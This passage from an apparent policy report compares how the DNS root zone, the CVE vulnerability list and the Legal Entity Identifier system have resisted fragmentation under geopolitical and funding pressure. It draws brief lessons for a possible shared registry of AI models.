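The US government lost its power to approve each change, but it kept its jurisdiction. The *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016) is a contract between Verisign, a Delaware company, and ICANN, a California nonprofit, and both must obey American courts and sanctions law. *Control is Dead Long Live Control* (2022), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, raises a narrower objection. The operators copy the list from a "hidden master", a Verisign server that the public cannot query, and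 PIR Center found no mention of it in Verisign's agreement with the US government. The 2016 contract fills most of that gap by making Verisign answerable to ICANN for distributing the list. Verisign still has the job, according to Murphy's *Verisign gets eight more years running the root* (2024). It and its predecessors have done it since 1993.

### Geneva and Tunis

The American role first became a major diplomatic dispute at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted governments, or a UN body, to take over from ICANN and its American supervisor. The delegates in Geneva could not agree and asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group. In June 2005 the United States declared that it would keep authorising changes to the root. That September the European Union, which had mostly sided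 with Washington, proposed a new intergovernmental arrangement, and some commentators began to discuss splitting the root.

The critics' case grew stronger that summer, when the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a contract it was negotiating for .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans complained. Other governments objected too, and ICANN rejected .xxx before approving it in 2011. Deciding what to add to the list can be very political, even though the list itself may hold little.

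In *WSIS and the Splitting of the Root*, published on CircleID, the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton expected that Microsoft and Vixie, whose server software supplied the default list of root servers, would have a large say in any switch to a rival root. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had concluded that a split was not worrying, because rival roots would be under strong pressure to stay consistent. Templeton replied that governments wanted control so they could get their way in disputes, and a root that had to match the original would not help them do that. He thought a rebellion could succeed only if nearly every country apart from the United States moved together, in which case American administrators would have to follow.

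In 2005, governments agreed to the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), and the United States kept its power to approve changes to the root. In return, critics of that power got an annual discussion forum, a promise of "enhanced cooperation" among governments, and an assurance about their own domains. A document from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises paragraph 63 of the agenda as a rule that countries should stay out of decisions about another country's domain.

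Country-code domains caused ICANN less trouble than .xxx because ICANN did not choose the codes. Postel had decided in 1994 to take the two-letter codes from a list maintained by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), because he did not want the root's administrators to decide what counted as a country. Each code has a local operator, and governments have gained more influence over the choice of operator.

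### China's own names and a copy of the root

Most people in China do not write in the Latin alphabet, but until 2010 every top-level domain used it. In February 2006 the *People's Daily* reported that China would introduce Chinese-character versions of .com, .net and .cn, and that users would no longer depend on servers under ICANN's management. Foreign commentators took this as the start of a split in the root.

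China's domain registry, CNNIC, denied it. Its system relied on software that quietly added .cn to the end of a Chinese-character name, so that an ordinary resolver could find it under China's branch. New.net's browser add-on had done the same with .net. People without the software could not use the short form, but the names did not conflict with anyone else's. In 2010 ICANN added .中国 ("China") to the root, and CNNIC no longer needed the workaround for it. Russia's Cyrillic domain, .рф, entered the root the same year.

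A second Chinese grievance was that no Chinese organisation ran any of the thirteen root server identities. In 2014 Vixie and CNNIC promoted a technical standard that would have allowed more than thirteen, but the internet's standards body did not adopt it. Vixie then helped to start the Yeti project with WIDE, a Japanese research group, and the Beijing Internet Institute, which is affiliated with China's BII Group.

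Yeti's operators took ICANN's list, removed its signature, replaced the official root servers with their own, and signed the result with their own key. They used this network, which grew to 25 servers, to study practical matters such as changing keys, running more servers, and letting several parties sign the same list. A resolver that accepted the Yeti key got the same answers about .com or .cn as everyone else, so Yeti was Type 1 competition, like Grundmann's ORSN.

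A paper supported by the World Economic Forum accused Yeti of in effect creating an alternate root. Vixie denied that the project supported an inconsistent list but agreed that it was a "precise blueprint" for building one. He wanted any country that lost trust in ICANN to have the skills to run its own root. The Internet Governance Project defended his right to experiment but thought it a terrible mistake to encourage national roots while the American handover was still under way. It also thought people overstated the danger of a split, because a country's trade and security depended on the shared names.

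Yeti showed that leaving the single root is technically easy, since a few institutions can copy the whole root list and run it. China could order its providers to use such a copy, but it has not done so. Chinese organisations instead host copies of several official root servers, so the country has local access to the standard list.

### Russia's national name system

On 1 May 2019 President Vladimir Putin signed what Russians call the sovereign internet law. Its sponsors cited an aggressive American cyber strategy and said the Russian internet had to keep working if it was cut off from abroad. The law allows Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, to take over the routing of traffic in an emergency, and it requires providers to install state-supplied filtering equipment. It also created a national domain name system, which providers have had to use since 2021. This system keeps its own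 copies of the data needed to look up names, so look-ups can continue if the foreign root servers are unreachable.

This is also normally a copy with the same names, but unlike ORSN's, it is compulsory. Russia passed the law two and a half years after the US government gave up its approval power, so the handover had evidently not persuaded the Russian government that it was safe.

The authorities have used the filters more visibly. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter by targeting t.co, its domain for short links. The filter also caught other addresses containing those characters, including microsoft.com and reddit.com. In December 2024 people in parts of the North Caucasus lost access to many foreign services for about a day during a test. The Digital Ministry had told state bodies in March 2022 to move their sites to name servers inside Russia, while denying that it planned to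 disconnect the country. None of this changed who owns any top-level domain.

The worst known failure of Russian domain names happened in January 2024, when a mistake with the cryptographic keys for .ru made many Russian sites unreachable for several hours. The root was working normally, and the error was in the branch that Russians run themselves.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. He asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru and .рф and the Soviet-era .su, help cancel the security certificates of sites that used them, and shut down four root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). He argued that propaganda websites had helped make Russia's crimes possible and that the measures would lead people to reliable information elsewhere.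 He was separately asking RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw those of its Russian members.

Marby refused two days later. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes his reasons. He said ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". For country-code domains, it mostly checks requests from authorised people within the country, and no agreed policy allowed it to disconnect a domain on its own initiative. He thought the system could not work if it acted on one country's requests about another's internal affairs, and that doing so would permanently damage trust in it. David Olive, an ICANN vice-president, added that the daily running of country-code domains was a local responsibility, in a note that Peregrine (2022) forwarded as *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*. RIPE NCC and the Internet Society,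 a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, also opposed disconnecting Russia.

ICANN could technically have made the deletion, but its rules prevented it. ICANN's *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* lists deletions among the ordinary changes that ICANN may send to Verisign. ICANN could also have switched off the four servers Fedorov named, because they all share the address of the L root server, which it operates. That would have achieved little, since Russian resolvers would have turned to the other root servers.

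Deleting .ru would have had larger effects, though perhaps not the ones Fedorov wanted. Resolvers keep the root's answers for up to two days, so .ru sites would have disappeared abroad by the third day. Russian providers could have kept the old entry, as the 2019 law had prepared them to do, and their customers would still have reached both .ru and foreign sites. This would have been Type 2 competition, with Russia holding the longer list. Both independent and official .ru sites would have lost their foreign readers, but the state broadcaster RT would have stayed reachable abroad because its address, rt.com, is under .com. Other governments would have had a good reason to prepare their own copies of the root.

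Domain Incite saw nothing in Marby's letter to prevent ICANN from retiring .su under a general policy for any domain whose country no longer exists.

### The UN review and the Doha conference

Twenty years after Tunis, the UN General Assembly reviewed what the summit had agreed. In November 2025 SpaceDaily carried an AFP report that some proposals would take the management of internet addresses away from ICANN. Kurtis Lindqvist, ICANN's new head, told AFP that most countries he had met, including former sceptics, thought the current model worked.

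The UN General Assembly adopted its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) on 17 December without a vote. In it, governments agreed that running the internet must remain "global and multi-stakeholder", with companies, engineers and civil society taking part alongside states. They promised to cooperate against fragmentation, urged one another not to shut the internet down, and made the discussion forum created at Tunis permanent.

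Afnic, the French domain registry, notes that many disagreements remained despite this consensus. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, describes the same resolution as consolidating a "multilateral" approach, which usually means one led by governments. The resolution's paragraph on internet governance does not support that reading, but the resolution also repeats the Tunis promise of "enhanced cooperation", which governments have interpreted in different ways since 2005.

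The argument moved to the ITU's four-yearly conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed widening the ITU's remit into matters that other bodies already handle. CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* reported that China had proposed changes to a resolution on governments' role in multilingual domain names, but that the public register did not show whether China wanted that role to grow or shrink. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the final texts. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how they had settled the internet proposals, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported the next day. An ITU resolution could add to the political pressure on ICANN, but it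 cannot change the root list, which ICANN and Verisign edit under a private contract.

### What did split

A government that wants to control what people read gains little by changing the root. It can block a single site by ordering internet providers' resolvers to return an error or a false address. It can also forge DNS replies in transit, filter traffic by destination, or cut off internet access.

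China forges replies on a large scale. When a user looks up a banned site, equipment on the network sends back a false address before the real answer arrives. In March 2010 an engineer at Chile's domain registry found that some queries to a root server in Beijing were returning false addresses for Facebook and other sites. The machine was a copy of the I root server, and neighbouring networks had been sending it foreign traffic. The I root's Swedish operator stopped offering the copy to networks outside China. In 2016 the Internet Governance Project thought that tampering with root queries was uncommon, easy to evade and hard to confine to one country, as it had been in the Beijing case. Blocking at lower levels has become routine, including in democracies. The week ICANN refused Fedorov's request, the European Union banned RT and Sputnik, and providers in its member states began blocking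 their websites.

Domain names have kept the same owners everywhere, even where governments block access to them. People in Beijing cannot open facebook.com, but officials there and in Berlin agree about which company holds the name, and readers in one city will know which site a report from the other is about. A conflicting root would destroy that agreement, but blocking does not. Regulators even depend on the agreement, because a blacklist works only if each name on it refers to one known site.

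### Why no government left

The disputes support some of the explanations better than others.

| Event | Explanations it supports | Explanations it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva and Tunis, 2003–2005 | Network effect; country-code domains | End of American control |
| Chinese-character domains, 2006–2010 | Network effect; country-code domains | Default settings |
| Yeti, from 2015 | Network effect; thin root list | None clearly |
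| Russia's law, 2019 | Network effect | Default settings; end of American control |
| Ukraine's request, 2022 | Refusal to punish; country-code domains; thin root list | None clearly |
| UN review, 2025 | End of American control, weakly | None clearly |

The network effect is the most broadly supported explanation. Every state or institution that built an alternative kept the existing names and, at most, added to them. But the network effect cannot be the whole explanation. Mueller expected that a country whose people communicate mostly with one another might escape it, and China, with about a billion internet users and its own large platforms, is the obvious candidate. China already runs .cn and .中国 under its own rules and can block any foreign site. A conflicting root would have broken its companies' links with foreign customers and given its censors almost no new power. Country-code domains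 and blocking probably did as much as the network effect to keep China in the common system, because they met its demands with less disruption.

Default settings explain why individual administrators stayed put. They are a weak explanation for states, since Russia changed its providers' arrangements by law.

American control of the root ended too late to explain how the root survived its first decade of protest, but the handover may have helped in 2022. Under the old procedure, deleting .ru would have needed an American official's approval in the same week that Washington was imposing sanctions on Russia, and many governments would have seen ICANN's refusal to delete it as an American decision. ICANN might well have refused anyway, since Iran and North Korea kept their domains throughout the years of American approval. The consensus at the UN in 2025 is also slight evidence that the handover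 helped, because delegates no longer had an American veto to argue about, but twenty years of reliable service could explain the consensus equally well.

ICANN refused to punish Russia in large part because the list records so little. The .ru entry shows which servers to ask and does not certify that Russia deserves a domain, so Marby could keep it without appearing to endorse anything. If the list had also recorded whether a country complied with international law, leaving the Russian entry unchanged would have been a political statement.

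A shared list of AI models would be easier to defend if it were equally thin, giving only each model's number, its developer and pointers to each country's own records. Governments could then ban a model at home without disputing what its number refers to. If the list also recorded which models were safe or lawful, its keeper would face requests like Fedorov's from the start. The keeper would also lack an advantage that ICANN has, because ICANN takes its list of countries from ISO and no comparable body has yet settled what counts as a separate model.

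## The CVE list of software flaws and its near loss of funding

Security specialists refer to software flaws by numbers from a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, an American nonprofit, has run the list since 1999, and the US government pays for it. Governments have fought over it much less than over the internet's root. But the list nearly stopped in April 2025, because an American agency did not extend MITRE's contract until the last night.

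### What one CVE number refers to

In December 2021 administrators around the world learned of a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers had built into thousands of products. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2021-44228, where 2021 is the year in which somebody reserved the number or made the flaw public, and 44228 is a serial number that contains no information about Log4j.

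One CVE number covers a flaw wherever the same faulty code appears, so a bank's payment software and a video game that both contain Log4j share a number for the same flaw. Flaws that a developer could fix separately get separate numbers. The first repair to Log4j left a gap in some unusual configurations, and that gap got its own number, CVE-2021-45046. These rules leave room for argument, but they give several hundred issuers a common idea of what counts as one entry.

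A CVE number can be in use before its record is published. An issuer may reserve a number while the flaw is still secret, use it in private messages with the software's maker, and publish the details once a fix is ready. In the CVE Program's glossary, "Reserved but Public" describes a number that people already mention in public but whose record the issuer has not published.

Most organisations encounter CVE numbers through their security software. When a hospital's scanner finds an old copy of Log4j on a server, it reports CVE-2021-44228. The technicians search for that number in their suppliers' notices to see which suppliers have released a fix. Government warnings about flaws under attack and the firewall rules that block the attack use the same number. The firms behind these products need no agreements with one another because they can match their data by CVE number.

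Without the CVE list, technicians would have to compare written descriptions of flaws, and there are far too many for that. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries between January and 18 September 2026, or over 250 a day, and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. AI tools that find flaws are part of the reason.

Many scanners read the list through the National Vulnerability Database, an American government copy that adds severity scores and other details. When its funding ran short in early 2024, it stopped adding those details to many entries. It had still not fully recovered by the autumn of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program*.

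### Issuers, roots and top-level roots

In May 2026 the list had 510 issuers from 42 countries and one more with no country, by the count of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The program calls them CVE Numbering Authorities. Many are companies that number the flaws in their own products, and others are research groups or national emergency teams. Two kinds of supervisor stand above them:

- A root recruits and trains issuers in its area, makes sure they follow the rules and settles their disputes.
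- A top-level root runs a whole branch of roots and issuers and reports to the CVE Board. Its branch includes an issuer of last resort, for flaws that no other issuer covers.

For several years there were two top-level roots, MITRE and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that funds the program. CISA's branch covers makers of industrial control systems and medical devices, according to Security Magazine's *CISA to oversee CVE numbering authorities for industrial control systems*. MITRE's issuer of last resort does not handle flaws in CISA's branch. A root may add rules for the issuers below it, but the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, in force since August 2026, forbid any that conflict with the common rules.

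A CVE root is unlike the single root of the DNS. It is more like a regional manager, and there can be many.

CVE issuers also control less than domain owners in the DNS, who each control a piece of the namespace. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, may issue CVE numbers only within its scope, which is its own software. The numbers come from a common pool that MITRE manages as the program's secretariat, and nothing in the identifier CVE-2021-44228 shows that Apache issued it. An issuer can reserve some numbers in advance, but it needs the central service to get more.

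Issuers sometimes disagree about whether something is a flaw. In its minutes for 7 January 2026, the CVE Board (2026) describes a case in which a software maker did not regard a reported problem as a vulnerability. A second issuer sided with the researcher and appealed to MITRE, which put the two issuers in touch, and the second issuer eventually published the record. Software makers have a motive to deny flaws in their own products, so being able to appeal is an important safeguard. However, Board members complained that such disputes run through e-mail threads across several organisations, which makes it hard to see who decided what. Similar disputes would arise if AI developers issued the identifiers for their own models, since a developer might prefer to keep the old identifier for a substantially changed model.

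### April 2025

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE executive, warned the CVE Board that the government's contract with MITRE was about to expire. His letter leaked so quickly that Beardsley, a board member, heard about it in about a dozen chat groups before he saw the e-mail (*CVE Marches On*, 2025). MITRE said it would keep the website up but add no new entries after 16 April (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Barsoum expected national databases, security products and emergency response to deteriorate. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, compared losing the list to tearing the card catalogue out of every library at once.

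Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA used an option in the contract to extend it late that night. The extension was for 11 months. CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program* reports that the rescue came about 17 hours after the warning.

The reason for the delay is still unclear. A week later, CISA said there had been no funding issue, only a contract administration problem that it had solved in time. Pete Allor, a board member, thought that CISA, its parent department and MITRE had not worked out how to negotiate with each other. The two explanations are compatible, but Allor's makes CISA's denial less reassuring, because a list that can stop over an administrative problem is hardly safer than one that can stop for lack of money.

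If the contract had lapsed, existing CVE numbers would still have worked, because many databases hold copies of them. But the program expected to record about 45,000 new flaws in 2025, so a one-month lapse would have left about 3,700 without a number. Ben Edwards, a researcher at the security firm Bitsight, predicted that many organisations would try to fill the gap and that a long period of chaos would follow. Each organisation would presumably have given the same flaws its own names, which someone would later have had to match.

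American taxes pay for a small part of the numbering. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports nearly 23,500 new entries over six months of 2025, and US money paid for about 2,264 of them, or 9.6%. About 300 other organisations, which take part voluntarily, wrote entries in that period. But all of them need the central service to get new numbers and publish records, and one agency pays for that service. The DNS does not depend on a public budget in this way, because fees from domain names help to pay for its coordination. The network effect protects the CVE list from competitors, but it brings in no income because CVE numbers are free.

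### What the rivals wanted to change

Three alternatives to CVE appeared or drew attention within days of the funding scare. The press often described them as competitors, but they differ a good deal in how they would affect CVE's numbering of flaws.

ENISA opened a test version of the European Union Vulnerability Database that month. The NIS2 directive, a 2022 EU law, had already required the agency to build one, so the launch was not a reaction to the crisis. The database gives each flaw a number beginning with EUVD and lists the CVE number next to it. It adds information from software makers and national emergency teams, but CVE records are its main source, so it could not have taken over if CVE had stopped.

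The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) proposed a more thorough change, called GCVE. Each approved issuer gets its own number, which becomes part of every identifier it creates. CIRCL is issuer 1, so its identifiers begin with GCVE-1. Issuer 0 is reserved for the existing CVE list, so the Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-44228, becomes GCVE-0-2021-44228. The scheme extends CVE by keeping every old number, with a prefix, and letting new issuers assign their own without drawing on a common pool.

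GCVE's format includes the simple precaution that the imaginary registries Aster and Birch neglected, so two issuers cannot give the same identifier to different flaws. They can still give different identifiers to the same flaw, and this will happen more often the more independent they are. CIRCL's design accepts these duplicates so that no central body has to supply the numbers. This tradeoff looks good for AI models because there are few frontier models, so matching duplicate entries would take far less work than it does for tens of thousands of flaws a year.

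The CVE Foundation wanted to keep the numbers but replace the people in charge of them. Members of the CVE Board, including Allor, announced it on 16 April as a nonprofit with money from companies and several governments. Allor argued that CVE was "just a namespace" and that moving it would be fairly easy. The numbers are easy to copy, but it would be harder to persuade several hundred issuers, and the governments behind some of them, to move to a new operator on the same day. If only half had moved, two bodies would have been issuing numbers in the same format, and two different flaws could have received the same number for the first time.

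Easterly accused the founders of secretly preparing a takeover while they sat on the existing program's board. CISA objected that private companies would have a conflict of interest, because publishing a flaw can hurt the firm whose product contains it. That is a fair concern about the foundation's funding sources, but it applies equally to the existing list, in which software makers already decide most cases about their own products.

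In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made a fourth proposal, for a Global Vulnerability Catalog that would build on CVE. It would bring in more funders, including other governments, and give them a share in running it. Nicholas Leiserson, a lead author, told CyberScoop that governments posed the greatest risk of fragmentation and that the list would run into trouble unless they helped to govern and fund it. Allor wanted governments to contribute without getting a veto. The history of the DNS root supports Leiserson's point about the risk from governments.

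| Scheme | Backer | What happens to CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Vulnerability Database | ENISA | Copied, with a second number added |
| GCVE | CIRCL | Extended: old numbers keep their meaning and new issuers join |
| CVE Foundation | Members of the CVE Board | Kept, under a new operator |
| Global Vulnerability Catalog | Institute for Security and Technology | Kept as the starting point, with more funders |

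None of the four would have given an existing number a new meaning, just as New.net never tried to redefine .com.

### The contract of 2026

In September 2025 CISA claimed leadership of the program and promised to consider other funding sources and bring in more foreign participants. Board members disagreed, telling The Record that the United States was one of 470 contributors and did not set the program's policy. The 11-month extension was due to end in March 2026.

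On 21 January the CVE Board (2026) heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March and that plans ran well beyond that month. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Its sources said the program, previously funded with money left over at the end of CISA's budgeting, now had a protected budget line. Allor called this a huge change and began to wonder whether the foundation still needed to take over the list.

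Nobody outside the two organisations can check how durable the arrangement is. A board member has repeatedly asked at meetings to see the contract, but MITRE has refused on legal grounds. A Freedom of Information Act request has also gone unanswered. The cost is uncertain too. The Record gives the value of the earlier contract as $57.8 million without saying how many years it covered, and estimates of the annual cost from CyberScoop's sources range from $25 million to $60 million.

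The CVE Program describes its top-level roots as reporting to the board, which suggests that the board is in charge. CSO Online, however, describes the board as largely advisory and says MITRE makes the final decisions. The refusals support CSO Online's account, because a board that cannot read its operator's contract has little control over the operator. CISA may keep its promise of steady funding, but the list still has one main funder, and a later administration could reverse that commitment.

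### ENISA climbs the hierarchy

Europeans had several ways to respond to their dependence on Washington, and they have gone furthest in taking a larger part in running the American-funded program. ENISA became an issuer in January 2024 and a root, under MITRE's branch, on 20 November 2025. The CVE Program told members that ENISA would be responsible for EU member states and authorities, the network of national emergency teams, and any other issuer that chose to join, and that moving was voluntary.

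At a conference in Arizona in April 2026, an ENISA official said the agency was on its way to becoming a top-level root, perhaps in 2026 or early 2027. As a root, ENISA could bring new European issuers into the program and sit on the Council of Roots, where the supervisors work out how to apply the rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) quotes a colleague as saying that top-level status would add a seat on the CVE Board, which then had no European representatives.

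By early December ENISA had become a top-level root in the CVE program. 商傳媒's *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026), a Taiwanese news report relaying SC Media's coverage, describes ENISA as the third, after CISA and MITRE, and quotes its director, Juhan Lepassaar, about the new status.

ENISA's branch is growing mostly through new members. In May 2026, ENISA reported seven transfers from MITRE's branch and four new issuers. By August it had 20 issuers, eight moved from MITRE and twelve new. More than 90 European issuers had been eligible to move in May, so fewer than one in ten had done so after nine months. XWiki and Passbolt, two European software makers, joined on 2 and 3 December. LorinaB (2026) explains in *XWiki et CryptPad* that joining appealed to XWiki because it had to ask an outside issuer for numbers, and the delays made it hard to publish a warning and a fix together.

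The few that moved do not all have the same motive. DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteer security researchers, gave politics as a reason. In *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA*, DIVD praised its relationship with MITRE but said that American budget cuts and shifting priorities had shown the danger of relying on one organisation in one country. The slow rate of transfers suggests that most European issuers do not feel this strongly, or see little practical difference because the numbers they issue look the same whichever branch they are in.

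A more surprising member is CIRCL (2026), which became a CVE issuer under ENISA on 20 May. CIRCL designed GCVE and now issues ordinary CVE numbers too, and in its announcement it stressed the value of a common, globally recognised reference. Like the blockchain firms that applied to ICANN for domains, it had its own working scheme but still found it worthwhile to join the main one. But CIRCL gave up nothing by joining, because GCVE already treats CVE as one of its issuers.

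ENISA's promotion gives it a share of the program's supervision and probably some influence over its rules. Reports of the promotion mention no change in who runs the central service or who pays for it. If MITRE's contract lapsed, ENISA's issuers would face the same shortage of new numbers as everyone else. To remove that risk, Europe would have to pay for part of the central service or keep a second copy ready to run, much as Russia does with the DNS.

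### China

China has two large vulnerability databases. The China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) belongs to an evaluation centre that Western researchers link to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) belongs to the national computer emergency team. They list the Log4j flaw as CNNVD-202112-799 and CNVD-2021-95914. Entries in both normally include the CVE number, so readers can match them to the international list.

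The greater difference is who learns of a flaw and when. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. They also forbid publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, with narrow exceptions, and sharing unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

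An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw and reported it to Apache in November 2021, following the international custom for researchers. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing security information because the company had not told the government promptly.

Critics suspect that the state uses these reports to attack foreign systems before the makers can repair them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of flaws that nobody else knew about, but it inferred this from timing and sees only part of what the hackers do. In 2018, the security firm Recorded Future reported that the CNNVD database had changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries after the firm pointed out that dangerous flaws seemed to appear there late. This is direct evidence that someone was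 managing the record, though it doesn't show why.

Despite the Chinese rules, Huawei, ZTE, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Hikvision all issue CVE numbers. The Chinese and CVE rules can coexist because a company can reserve a CVE number without giving any details. Huawei can reserve a number, report the flaw to the ministry within two days, prepare a fix and then publish the record, without sending secret details abroad. The Chinese rules cause more trouble for an independent researcher in China who finds a flaw that the maker refuses to acknowledge. The route that settled the January dispute, through a second issuer and MITRE, would mean giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. If the researcher obeys the law, the flaw may never get a number.

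### One numbering scheme over several reporting regimes

Reports to different governments can identify a flaw by the same CVE number, and the governments do not dispute what the number means, but their reporting rules differ. A company that sells the same router in Shanghai and Stuttgart must tell the Chinese ministry about any flaw within two days. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives it 24 hours to send an early warning to European authorities, but only if attackers are already using the flaw or a severe incident has affected the product's security. The United States relies mostly on voluntary disclosure.

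CVE is therefore best described as one numbering scheme over several reporting regimes, with national databases that copy its numbers and add their own. It has held together partly because the shared part is small, like the DNS root list. A CVE record does not establish whether the software's maker acted lawfully or which government should have known first. So China can demand early secret reports, and the EU can set different deadlines, without any change by the CVE Board.

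A change in European law could still weaken this arrangement. According to CSO Online, people in Europe have begun to discuss amending the Cyber Resilience Act so that it refers to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE. Every company that sells software in Europe would then have a legal reason to use the European number, regardless of the network effect. Little would change at first, because the EU database already lists the CVE number beside its own. But if companies that had met their European duty stopped requesting CVE numbers, some flaws would be missing from the list that the rest of the world uses. ENISA says it wants to reinforce the shared list, not fragment it, and as a top-level root it now has more to lose from a split than it had in 2025.

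## The Legal Entity Identifier, one code issued by many bodies

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies, investment funds, public bodies and other organisations that take part in financial transactions. It spread mainly because financial regulators in many countries required it.

The code grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, when authorities could not see who owed what to whom in the market for privately negotiated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that traders should report these contracts to central databases. Such reports are hard to combine if one bank writes "Acme Holdings Limited" and another writes "ACME Hldgs" for the same company. In 2011 the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to recommend a worldwide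 code and a way to run it.

### How the code works

The parts of the BBC's code, 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL24, are as follows.

| Characters | Content | In the BBC's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Prefix of the issuer that first assigned the code | 5493 |
| 5–6 | Reserved, normally zeros | 00 |
| 7–18 | The issuer's own choice for this organisation | 0IBP32UQZ0KL |
| 19–20 | Check digits | 24 |

The prefix stops two issuers from giving the same code to different organisations, as Aster and Birch did. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, the group of regulators that supervises the system, also bars issuers from reusing a code, even after its holder has ceased to exist, and bars any organisation with a code from obtaining a second one. The LEI system is therefore meant to prevent duplicates, which GCVE, Luxembourg's scheme for software flaws, allows.

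The check digits catch typing errors. The international standard, which the programming reference site docs.rs quotes, uses division by 97:

1. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. The BBC's code becomes 5493000181125323026350202124.
2. Divide by 97. The remainder must be 1.

The division can be done in pieces, from left to right. Dividing 5493000 by 97 leaves 84. Putting the next two digits after that remainder gives 8418, which leaves 76 when divided by 97. This continues until the last step, where 5724 is 59 × 97 + 1, so the remainder is 1. If a clerk swaps the K and the L, the last step becomes 5924, which leaves 7, and the software rejects the code.

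A random string would pass the check about once in 97 tries. The check works without a registry, but it shows only that a code is well formed. To learn whether an issuer assigned the code, and to whom, a reader has to search the central database.

### Regulators, a foundation and 39 issuers

The Regulatory Oversight Committee dates from November 2012 and has more than 65 member authorities, plus 19 observers. A US Treasury official chairs it, and China's central bank sits on its executive committee. The oversight committee's *Members and Observers* lists a three-person secretariat, two from the US Treasury and one from the People's Bank of China.

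Below the committee is the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss nonprofit that the Financial Stability Board founded in 2014. It accredits issuers, tests their data and publishes all the records for free. According to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*, it had 65 employees and earned $18.6 million that year, almost all of it from a fixed fee that issuers pay for each code. It lost about $400,000. Unlike the CVE list, GLEIF does not depend on one government's contract, but issuers based in Europe paid about 81% of its fees and those based in Asia less than 7%. It could absorb the loss of its Chinese income far more easily than a European withdrawal.

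The issuers deal directly with organisations, checking each applicant's details against a source such as a business register. They charge for the code and for a yearly renewal, when the holder confirms that its record is still correct. *Accredited LEI Issuers* (2026), compiled by the issuer RapidLEI, lists 39 issuers, including Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange, the French statistics office and the Finnish patent office.

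An organisation can move from one issuer to another, such as from Bloomberg to the London Stock Exchange, and keep the same 20-character code, whereas a domain owner who moves from .com to .org gets a different name. After an organisation changes issuer, the code's prefix may no longer show who maintains the record.

This rule has already protected the system from the loss of its largest issuer. DTCC, an American company that settles securities trades, ran an issuer with 398,074 codes, or 17.1% of the world total, according to A-Team Insight. DTCC closed the service in August 2023. Its *GMEI Shutdown FAQ* explains that GLEIF then chose the new issuers, taking into account geography and the quality of each candidate's past work. Code holders had to deal with a different company but did not have to change any contracts or reports.

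China has had its own issuer since the early years. In August 2013 the committee approved the People's Bank of China as sponsor of an issuer run by the country's financial standards committee, according to WatersTechnology's *Chinese LEI Registrar Launches*. The current issuer is the Beijing National Institute of Financial Standardization. The LEI's designers could offer each country an issuer because the prefixes let them add as many as they liked, whereas the internet's root has only thirteen server identities.

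### No code, no trade

The strongest rule is probably in MiFID II, an EU law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018. Under it, an investment firm that must report its trades cannot execute one for a client that is eligible for a code but has none, according to the London Stock Exchange's *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)*. The rule applies to European firms but also affects their clients elsewhere, so a Brazilian fund that trades through a broker in Paris needs a code even if Brazilian law does not require one.

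Figures that A-Team Insight published after the law took effect imply about 1.4 million codes. By the end of July 2026 there were 3,390,204, according to GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). Newer rules have added to demand. Since May 2025 the Bank of England has required codes for financial institutions in CHAPS, the British system for large payments. The EU requires crypto-asset firms to have a code before they can get a licence.

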